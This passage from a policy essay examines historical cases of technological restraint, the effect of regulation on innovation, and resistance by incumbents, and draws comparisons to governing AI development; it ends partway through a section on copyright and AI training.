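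Poor economics can also be mistaken for restraint, and early electric cars are the most disputed example. Around 1900 they sold about as well in the United States as petrol cars. Maas attributes their decline to culture, because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Critics find this deeply implausible and blame the batteries of the time. Battery energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Others answer that engineering and culture can't be separated so neatly, since people thought of electric cars as feminine partly because they made shorter trips and needed no hand crank.

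Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) offered a third explanation after studying early American car models. They found that electric cars failed more because of a lack of infrastructure than because of inferior technology, and estimated that they would have prevailed if the power grid had spread 15 to 20 years earlier. Under any of these explanations, the case is not an example of restraint, because nobody decided to hold electric cars back. It is better evidence that technology could have taken a different path.

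Individual cases are therefore more informative than the totals, provided one asks the same questions of each: whether the technology was valuable or already failing commercially, how many people had to agree, whether they could detect violations, and whether the restraint lasted.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues warned Berg that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

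In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers worldwide to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was joining bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but researchers appear to have complied.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and ended the moratorium after seven months. In its place they set precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. Researchers doing riskier work had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the scientists agreed not to do some experiments at all. The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules in June 1976. The rules bound only researchers the agency funded, though companies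 generally followed them too.

There was little doubt that recombinant DNA technology was useful. Genentech used it to make human insulin in 1978, and regulators approved the product in 1982. Breaches of the safety rules were hard to detect because one laboratory experiment looks much like another. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco cloned a rat insulin gene using a ring of DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work, but outsiders learned of the breach only months later.

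Restraint in recombinant DNA research was easier because the field was small, its members knew each other, and most of them relied on the same public funders. Nobody was making money from the research yet, and Genentech was founded more than a year after the 1975 Asilomar conference. Paul Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists in publicly funded institutions should act early, because it will be too late once company scientists dominate a field. From 1978 the National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules as evidence grew that the dangers were smaller than people had feared. Asilomar is therefore a good example of a delay that gave people time to learn, but not of a society giving up a technology.

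### Heritable human genome editing

Changes to a human embryo's genes pass to later generations. After researchers began using the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos, scientists at an international summit in December 2015 called it irresponsible to create a baby this way before settling the safety questions and winning broad public agreement. The same month, the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of heritable editing, and it has renewed the ban since. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the law in 70 countries treats heritable editing as too dangerous.

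The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke this consensus in 2018. He announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The world found out largely because he wanted recognition. A clinic serving private clients would have less reason to publicize its work. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), the legal scholar Alta Charo says she fears that people will travel to countries with looser rules for genome editing.

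Most couples who carry a serious genetic disease have lost little from the refusal to edit embryos, because doctors can already create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test them and implant one without the mutation. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist in London, told Hunt that editing might eventually help a very small group of patients for whom testing isn't enough. NPR describes a couple who may belong to that group. The wife carries a mutation that causes bowel cancer, and several rounds of IVF produced only one healthy embryo, which she later miscarried.

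Edits that made people healthier or more intelligent than average would be a far greater temptation, and Grace counts forgoing them as a case of countries passing up a competitive advantage. The temptation is still mostly hypothetical because scientists know too little about how genes affect complex traits, but it could become real.

The safety objection has weakened. In 2026 teams at Cambridge and Columbia universities edited donated embryos with base editing, which changes one letter of DNA without cutting both strands. This reduced the risk of damage to whole chromosomes. Some embryos still had the change in only part of their cells, and some had changes in unintended places. Dietrich Egli, who led the Columbia work, thinks clinical use is still a long way off.

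Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* counted three start-ups considering plans to edit embryos for pregnancies. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and co-founder Cathy Tie set up Origin Genomics with a similar aim. Tie told NPR that she hopes her data will persuade Congress to lift its ban. The restraint has lasted more than a decade with one publicly known breach, but it has not yet been tested by a method that works reliably.

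### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. A six-month review had concluded that the weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. However, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes both superpowers as having advanced capabilities by then, which suggests that the United States gave up a technology of some use.

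Jonathan Tucker's *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that secret American field trials had shown biological weapons could kill on a mass scale. Tucker believes that Nixon, in renouncing them, wanted to persuade poorer countries that they weren't worth the effort, so that those countries wouldn't acquire a cheap rival to the atomic bomb. This supports Maas's warning that people mistake restraint for a judgement that a technology doesn't work. But the United States also had nuclear weapons, so it gave up much less than a country without them would have.

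The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and banned the weapons outright. It had no inspection system, and a laboratory that grows germs for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for war. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then violated it. According to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*, it expanded its programme a year later through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed 50,000 people at 52 sites.

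In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that American accusations about Sverdlovsk were true. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only from defectors. The first, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed in 1989 that it was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

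Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises research by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who found that the Soviet Union cheated partly because its officials believed the United States had never really stopped its own programme. Compliance is still a problem. A US State Department report, described in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, found that Russia, China and North Korea had failed to meet their commitments under the treaty.

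*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on AI treaties, argues that an agreement between rivals holds only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. By that standard the biological weapons treaty was very weak, because the Soviet programme ran for about sixteen years before the West learned its size. The United States came to little harm, partly because biological weapons could not neutralize its nuclear arsenal. A secret lead in a decisive technology would be much more dangerous.

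### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, promised in 1975 newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. For the next decade it maintained that the evidence was insufficient, and it supported the industry's lobbying against limits.

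The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, which was fairly easy because other propellants were available. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the following year DuPont supported an international limit. Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

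In early March 1988 DuPont still did not accept a complete ban on CFCs, and its chairman told three American senators that the science didn't call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over the Northern Hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

Historians disagree about DuPont's motives. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argued that DuPont saw an opportunity because it was well placed to sell CFC substitutes, which cost more and would not sell unless governments restricted CFCs. This explains DuPont's support for a treaty in 1986 better than its reversal in March 1988, when the main thing that had changed was the science. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, so even a bad outcome would not have threatened the firm.

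The treaty's designers gave countries reasons to join and to stay. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from the early 1990s richer countries paid for poorer ones to switch away from CFCs. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty. Governments tightened the limits repeatedly, so that rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996 and poorer countries did so by 2010.

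*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews a contrasting failure, the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The review cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead.

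Cheating on the CFC ban is also hard to hide. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used in foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, when they should have been falling. After scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down and emissions dropped again.

### Supersonic flight over land

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land in the United States in 1973. Aircraft that fly faster than sound create shock waves, which merge into a boom on the ground. Aerospace America reports that the ban followed complaints about annoyance and damage from military tests. In a 1964 experiment, the government subjected Oklahoma City to more than 1,200 booms over six months, and about a quarter of the residents it surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

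One agency could impose the ban across the largest aviation market, and people on the ground would have heard any violation. But supersonic airliners were already in commercial trouble. Congress had ended funding for an American design in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA dropped their options to buy the Anglo-French Concorde in January 1973, shortly before the ban became final. Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets. British Airways and Air France flew 14 of them, mostly across the Atlantic, until 2003.

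The effects of the ban and of fuel costs are hard to separate. The FAA had proposed the ban in 1970, so airlines knew well before 1973 that they might lose the overland routes. Closing those routes left manufacturers with fewer possible buyers to share the cost of a better design. By Wright's law, it also slowed improvement, because manufacturers gained less experience.

The United States is now moving to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land. President Trump ordered the repeal on 6 June 2025, and in March 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would also allow supersonic flights that make no boom at the surface (Weitering, 2026, *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land*). FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes replacing the speed limit with a noise limit, which would cap the boom's surface pressure at 0.11 pounds per square foot,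 compared with almost 2 for Concorde.

Pilots can meet such a limit at modest supersonic speeds by flying high in cold air. Sound travels faster in the warmer air below, which bends the shock waves upwards before they reach the ground. The FAA said in 1973 that its purpose was to protect people from booms and that quiet supersonic flight might one day be possible, so the proposal drops the speed restriction but keeps the original aim.

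National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) notes that airlines can't start commercial service until the FAA finishes further rules, including one on noise at take-off and landing. Environmental groups and noise campaigners are preparing to object. The executive order gave the agency until June 2027 to complete the new noise standard.

### Where restraint held

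| Case | What people gave up | Failing commercially? | Who had to agree | Could others see a breach? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Months of work on a very valuable method | No, but no products yet | A small field with shared funders | Rarely | Seven months, as planned |
| Heritable editing | A small medical gain over embryo testing | No market yet | Scientists and national governments | Often only if someone reveals it | So far, with one known breach |
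| Biological weapons | Effective weapons, less useful to nuclear powers | Not a commercial product | All states able to make them | Hardly | In the United States, but not in the Soviet Union |
| CFCs | Cheap chemicals with dearer substitutes | No | A few large producers, then all countries | Yes, in the atmosphere | Yes, with a breach that monitors caught |
| Supersonic flight over land | Faster travel for a few | Largely | One national regulator | Yes, by ear | 53 years, now giving way to a noise limit |

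Restraint was easiest where people had a substitute that was nearly as good, such as embryo testing, other refrigerants or ordinary jets. Recombinant DNA had no substitute, and scientists held it back only for months. This fits Barnett and colleagues' view that substitutes are important. But DuPont invested seriously in developing new refrigerants only once it expected limits on the old ones, which fits less well with their assumption that substitutes are already available.

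In most of the successful cases, it also helped that a small group had influence over the rest. Funders could withhold grants from biologists, and the FAA could ground an aircraft. DuPont's change of mind mattered because it was the largest producer in a concentrated industry. It also helped when the harm was specific enough to write a rule about, such as a sonic boom of a certain pressure or a type of experiment, because regulators or scientists could then revise the rule when the evidence changed.

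Both global treaties banned useful technologies, and the clearest difference between them was how easily governments could detect violations. Governments could measure CFCs in the air but could not inspect Soviet laboratories. Two treaties are too few to prove that detection explains their different results. The incentives for secrecy also differed, since a country gains a military advantage by hiding weapons but only a little money by hiding refrigerants.

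### How AI compares

AI is more general and more profitable than anything in the table, and Maas accepts that this makes restraint less likely. He notes that unilateral restraint tended to occur when a technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing profitable to sell during development. AI companies, however, sell every generation of their models. Other conditions that favor restraint, such as control by a single institution or strong public aversion, also seem weaker or absent in AI's case. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture the value of nuclear power or geoengineering.

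*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concludes that voluntary promises can help with early coordination but won't be enough when the incentives to defect are so strong. The recombinant DNA moratorium depended on goodwill, but it lasted only months and came before there was an industry, so it doesn't refute that conclusion.

Defenders of restraint reasonably reply to the point about generality that nobody has to give up the whole technology. People kept their refrigerators after the Montreal Protocol and kept flying after the supersonic ban. A limit on training the most capable models would likewise let businesses keep the AI they already use. The profits at stake would be the additional ones from the next model, which are still very large but smaller than the value of AI as a whole.

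Grace goes further, arguing that if a kind of AI would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, they have no economic incentive to build it. The argument works only if the makers believe the danger is that great. DuPont gave up CFCs when scientists could show it measurements of the damage. Those who fear an AI catastrophe have warning signs and forecasts but no comparable measurement, and by the time they had one it might be too late to act.

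It is less clear whether governments could track AI development. AI Impacts thinks the lessons of nuclear power will transfer better if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that governments can track. Frontier training does need very large data centres today, but a data centre training a new model may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine.

AI Impacts also worries about how many failures the world could withstand. The extra CFC-11 from eastern China did a little more damage to the ozone layer, and scientists had years to find the source. If a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, rules that worked as well as the Montreal Protocol, which had one serious breach in three decades, might not be enough.

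## How much does regulation slow innovation?

Most regulation makes products slower or more expensive to bring to market, rather than banning a technology or suspending work on it. Economists' estimates of how much this reduces innovation range from a few per cent to more than half, but critics have given good reasons to lower the largest ones.

### New drugs after 1962

Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ruled within 180 days that the company had not shown it to be safe. Then thalidomide, a drug sold in Europe, caused severe birth defects, and Congress passed amendments that might otherwise have failed. They required companies to prove that a drug was both safe and effective, gave the FDA control over clinical tests, and removed the 180-day deadline.

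In the twelve years up to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with a new active ingredient. In the eight years afterwards they introduced 16.1. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, fitted a simple model to data from 1948 to 1962:

n = k · (N* − N)

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, N the number already developed, N* the number companies would like to have, and k the share of the gap they close each year. N* depends on how many prescriptions doctors write and how much patients spend on doctors. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number was 25 lower, and Peltzman blamed the law for the whole difference. He estimated that the net harm to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases, though his estimate left out any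 gain in safety.

The model used only 15 years of data and accounted only for demand, so its estimate of the law's effect included the effects of anything else that changed after 1962. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

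In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where companies had the same science and had lived through the same thalidomide scandal but did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, which leaves a factor of roughly two for the American law. Their full analysis found that regulation multiplied the cost of each new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, a little over a third of the total rise. They chose their assumptions so that any error would understate the law's effect. For example, they treated the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation, although Britain had introduced its own safety reviews in 1963.

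Part of the cost came from patent time lost to trials and FDA review. *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals* (Hemphill and Sampat, 2025) gives the example of a company that received a patent in 1970 and finished its trials in 1975, leaving only 12 of the patent's 17 years. In 1984 Congress kept the requirement for proof but let companies recover the time the FDA spent on review and half the time they spent on trials, up to five years. Looser rules can also discourage innovation. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that this happens when generic drugs become easier to sell, although consumers gain more from the extra competition.

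### French firms with 49 employees

French companies take on new duties when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of the payroll. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this threshold to study about 182,000 firms between 1994 and 2007. The share of firms holding patents increased with size, but it dipped just below 50 employees and rose more slowly above that level.

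The dip could have other causes, so the study also looked at how firms responded when foreign demand for their products grew. A 10 per cent larger market led to about 1.1 per cent more patents on average. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, presumably because growing would have brought them under the rules.

Aghion and colleagues then used an economic model to extend the result from firms near the threshold to the whole country. They estimated that the rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7 per cent, which lowers France's yearly growth from about 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. This extension is the weak part of the analysis. When they allowed for uncertainty in the size of the implied tax, the middle half of their estimates for lost innovation ran from 1 to 10.5 per cent.

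The missing patents were minor. The dip below 50 employees was barely visible among the most-cited tenth of patents. Studies of other labour rules disagree with this finding and with each other. Griffith and Macartney (2014) found that laws protecting workers from dismissal reduced radical innovation but not minor improvements, and some American studies found that such laws increased innovation.

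### Apps after the EU's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47 per cent. Success is hard to predict, so the number of new apps that later became popular fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

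The law covers any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based, so Janßen and colleagues had no obvious group of unaffected apps for comparison. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed to Apple's App Store, where the number of apps held steady as the law took effect and then resumed an earlier, gentler decline. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, its first removal on that scale in ten years. The number of apps in its store began to drop almost two months before the law took effect.

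The clear-out probably explains a large part of the disappearances. It is a weaker explanation for the fall in new apps, though Google was also tightening its checks on those. The best evidence that the law had an effect is Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey doesn't measure how many apps were lost because of the law overall, but it makes it hard to argue that none were.

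### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the example people cite most often to show that regulation can cripple a technology. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, American builders needed 40 to 60 months for a plant that they finished in the 1960s, but usually 150 to 200 months for a reactor of the same type by the late 1970s. Construction costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

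Other countries did better at controlling nuclear construction costs. In France, costs roughly doubled between the late 1970s and 2000. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compiles cost histories for 349 reactors and finds that costs fell in South Korea. It concludes that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, criticised the original paper for ignoring problems with the French figures and for using "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. Interest is a large part of the cost of a delay, so overnight figures understate the harm when regulators hold up construction. There is also little independently verified cost data for South Korea.

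Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, found that nuclear costs in seven countries turned from falling to rising in the late 1960s and 1970s, mostly before Three Mile Island. That timing doesn't fit a purely American explanation. The accident made the cost problem much worse in the United States, where about a third of all reactors were under construction at the time.

To find out how much regulation contributed, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, studied 107 American plants. Cost per unit of capacity had more than doubled each time the country's total capacity doubled, the reverse of what Wright's law predicts. They then examined the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They put the causes of that rise at roughly:

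| Cause | Share of the rise |
|---|---|
| Safety inspections and checks that interrupted the work | 30% |
| Other losses of productivity on site, such as missing tools and materials | 40% |
| Redesign and new procedures | 30% |

The 30 per cent for safety checks is closer to a minimum than a best guess. Engineers redesigned the building partly for safety, so that it could cool itself in an emergency, and this required a much thicker steel shell. Regulation probably also caused some of the lost productivity indirectly. But the building accounts for only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost, and the shares may differ elsewhere.

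Changing rules may have done more damage to nuclear construction than strict ones. A 1988 government cost database listed builders' constant design changes to meet new requirements among the reasons for rising costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues also cite research showing that costs fell in France when the same firm built several plants of the same model.

### Rules that change what people invent

Regulation can also push companies towards inventions they would otherwise have neglected. The business scholar Michael Porter argued in the 1990s, partly with Claas van der Linde, that well-designed environmental rules lead firms to find better methods, and that the savings sometimes exceed the cost of complying. This became known as the Porter hypothesis. The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney objected that firms don't usually need a regulator to make them do something profitable.

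In 1997, Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer used data on American manufacturing to test whether environmental regulation encourages innovation. Industries whose compliance costs rose went on to spend more on research, but they didn't file noticeably more patents. Later studies have mostly supported the modest claim that environmental rules encourage environmental innovation, but they are much more divided on whether firms gain enough from that innovation to cover the cost of complying.

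Some of the clearest evidence that policy can change the direction of research comes from fuel prices. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) studied patents in the car industry, where companies face different fuel prices and taxes depending on the countries they sell in. A 10 per cent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 per cent more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars and about 6 per cent fewer on combustion engines. Firms that had already worked on clean cars were more likely to continue, which suggests that a temporary push can have lasting effects.

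Regulation that redirects innovation could still slow it. Companies filed far more patents on combustion engines than on clean cars, so the total could fall even as the clean share rose. Rules that require a particular device also give firms little reason to look for a better one, whereas a fuel tax rewards any invention that saves fuel.

Rules can also steer research unintentionally. In France, rules meant to protect workers gave firms just below 50 employees a reason to automate. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that these firms responded to growing demand with more patents on labour-saving machinery and fewer patents of other kinds.

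### Did regulation lower long-run growth?

The effect depends heavily on the kind of rule. Ordinary business rules like those in France seem to reduce innovation by between 1 and 10 per cent. American drug law, which requires proof before sale, roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. The proposal in Observer to test AI models like new drugs would adopt this more expensive kind of rule.

How long the loss lasts depends on whether a rule raises the price of a product or the cost of invention. If a rule doubles a product's price once, exponential improvement in the technology makes up the loss in one doubling time, which would be about 1.7 years for the performance per dollar of AI chips. If a rule doubles the cost of each new invention, the same research budget pays for half as many inventions every year while the rule is in force.

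The 1962 law raised the cost of invention as well as delaying particular drugs. But it explains only a small part of Eroom's law, the decline in drug research productivity from 1950 to 2010, because a twofold loss equals about nine years of that decline. Later rules presumably contributed to the decline, but so did the other causes that Scannell and colleagues identified.

Economists disagree about whether less research lowers growth permanently. In the model behind the French estimate, it does. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, favours models in which ideas get harder to find as technology advances:

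growth rate = R · A^(−β)

R is research effort, A is the level of technology, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If a rule cuts R by 5.7 per cent, A grows more slowly at first. As A falls behind its old path, the remaining ideas are easier to find than they would have been, and growth recovers to its old rate. A ends up a fixed percentage below the level it would have reached without the rule. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity halves every 13 years, which implies a β of about 3 if technology grows 1.7 per cent a year.

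The table shows how far the French rules would hold technology back under each model.

| Years after the rules begin | Loss if growth stays lower | Loss if growth recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 9.4% | 1.9% |

Even the larger loss after a century equals only about six years of growth. The data can't show which of the two models is right, because their predictions hardly differ in the first decade.

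American nuclear power is the only case here in which improvement stopped for decades, and regulation was one of several causes. Builders learn by building, so when rising costs halt construction, costs can stay high long afterwards. The effect was largely limited to the United States. China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the world median since 1990.

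## Can people who stand to lose from a technology hold it back?

Regulators often act on complaints, and the loudest tend to come from people with something to lose, such as firms with a product to protect, workers, copyright owners or the neighbours of a building site. On their own, these groups can usually delay a technology in one place or market. Their resistance tends to fail when rivals elsewhere go ahead, unless the state takes their side.

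### Companies that bury inventions

In 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, built an answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. According to Communications of the ACM, AT&T soon ordered the lab to stop all research into magnetic tape, and the work stayed hidden until the historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the 1990s. Executives worried about the privacy of telephone calls, according to Recording History's *AT&T's Response*. Smithsonian Magazine, drawing on Clark's research, reports that AT&T expected people to use the telephone much less if the other person might be recording.

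The order did little to stop magnetic tape. The German company BASF developed it in 1935, and the Allies found German tape recorders at the end of the Second World War, according to *How Ma Bell Killed Audio Recording* (Owsinski, 2010). American companies were selling their own by the late 1940s. Answering machines, however, didn't sell widely until the 1980s, partly because they needed cheap electronics. AT&T's resistance also played a part, and it lasted longest where the government backed the company's monopoly. AT&T forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment to its network, and federal regulators largely upheld that rule until 1968.

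Light bulbs are a more doubtful case. In 1924 the world's main manufacturers, including Osram of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands, formed the Phoebus cartel. Members agreed that bulbs should last 1,000 hours, and the cartel tested their bulbs and fined companies whose bulbs lasted longer. Some earlier bulbs had lasted 2,500 hours, according to *Incandescent Light Bulb Lifetime*, a forum post. IEEE Spectrum's *The Story Behind the Story Behind the Great Lightbulb Conspiracy* recounts how the historian Markus Krajewski found letters and reports in Osram's archive showing that the cartel set out to make bulbs wear out sooner.

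The cartel had an engineering defence for shorter-lived bulbs, because a hotter filament gives more light for the same electricity but burns out sooner. As a rule of thumb, running a bulb at 5 per cent below its rated voltage more than doubles its life, but cuts its light by about 16 per cent and its power use by only 8 per cent. The electricity costs far more than the bulb, so a shorter life can save customers money. Britain's Monopolies Commission dismissed the charge of planned obsolescence as misconceived, according to *Phoebus cartel*, an encyclopedia article. The archive is good evidence of the members' motives, but the cartel probably held the technology back very little, because manufacturers went on selling 1,000-hour bulbs after it broke up in 1939.

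A firm can also buy a competing invention and abandon it. Suppose an old drug earns its maker $100 million a year, and a small company is developing a rival that would earn $60 million and cut the old drug's profit to $50 million. If the old drug's maker owned both, it would earn $120 million, only $20 million more than it does now. If finishing the new drug costs the equivalent of $40 million a year, the old drug's maker would not finish it, but the small company would, expecting a net gain of $20 million a year. The old drug's maker would pay up to $50 million a year to keep the rival off the market. Both companies therefore do better if the small one sells, in which case patients never get the new drug.

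Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2020), in *Killer Acquisitions*, tested whether drug companies buy competing projects to shut them down. Their summary for Microeconomic Insights describes data on more than 16,000 drug projects from more than 4,000 companies. Projects bought by a firm that already sold a drug for the same disease, working in the same way, were about 23 per cent less likely to continue in development than similar projects bought by other firms. The gap was concentrated in markets with little competition. They estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of drug acquisitions, or about 50 a year, were made to end the project. The published version, *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), adds that a disproportionate number of these deals fell just below the size that triggers antitrust review.

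A notorious example is Acthar, a treatment for a rare form of epilepsy in infants. Its owner, Questcor, bought the rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, in 2013 and soon stopped developing it, according to *Killer acquisitions lead to decreased innovation and competition* from Equitable Growth. Acthar cost about $40 a vial in 2000 and $39,000 by 2019. In 2017 the company that had bought Questcor paid $100 million to settle a government lawsuit and agreed to license Synacthen to a competitor. Suppression worked for a few years because Acthar had hardly any other rivals. AI has several competing developers, and many of the established companies with the most to lose from it, such as Google in web search, are building it themselves.

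### Workers and the government's choice of side

Between 1811 and 1813, English textile workers who called themselves Luddites broke machines that threatened their wages. Stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire began the attacks, and wool finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire followed. In 1812 Parliament made breaking a stocking frame punishable by death. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men.

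In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argued that the Luddites failed because the government no longer sided with people like them. For centuries European rulers had feared unrest among craftsmen more than they valued new machines. England banned a machine for finishing woollen cloth in 1551, and several German cities banned the ribbon loom in the seventeenth century. By the late eighteenth century, merchants and manufacturers had more influence in Britain, and ministers needed trade to compete with other powers. Parliament repealed the old laws protecting wool workers in 1809, three years before the Luddite attacks in Yorkshire.

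Frey's argument explains the timing well. The effect of the government's choice alone is harder to judge, because Britain also had high wages and cheap coal, which the economist Robert Allen sees as the main reason British employers mechanised first. A government that protected the wool workers would have given up more by doing so than earlier governments did.

English farm labourers had more success in 1830, when they destroyed hundreds of threshing machines in the Swing riots. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged this the most effective machine-breaking of the century, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The national government punished the rioters harshly, but some local magistrates had urged farmers to give up the machines. This local support was enough for the riots to succeed because many farmers gained little from the machines, which mainly saved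 cheap winter labour.

Hollywood's writers and actors won narrower protection in 2023, after strikes of 148 and 118 days. Under the writers' three-year agreement, studios could not count AI-generated text as a writer's work or require writers to use AI, and had to tell writers if any material they were given was AI-generated. Actors won the right to refuse a digital copy of themselves and to be paid for its use. Studios also had to notify the actors' union and bargain with it before using a wholly artificial performer in place of a human.

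These terms bound only the companies that signed. Video-game performers had to strike for almost a year, from July 2024, to win similar protections. In September 2025 a London company, Particle6, presented an AI-generated actress called Tilly Norwood. The American actors' union condemned the project and reminded studios of their contractual duties, but could do little else. The terms have therefore given workers some control over how their employers use AI, but have not limited how capable the models become. The writers did not settle whether companies could train AI on their scripts. They only reserved the right to object, and the question went to the courts.

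### Does copyright slow AI development or only make it dearer?

American trial judges have treated training and piracy differently. In June 2025 a California judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, which lets people copy protected work without permission for some purposes. But he held that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use, according to the law firm Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026). The same week another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but warned that a better-argued case might succeed if AI output diluted the market for the original works, according to The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

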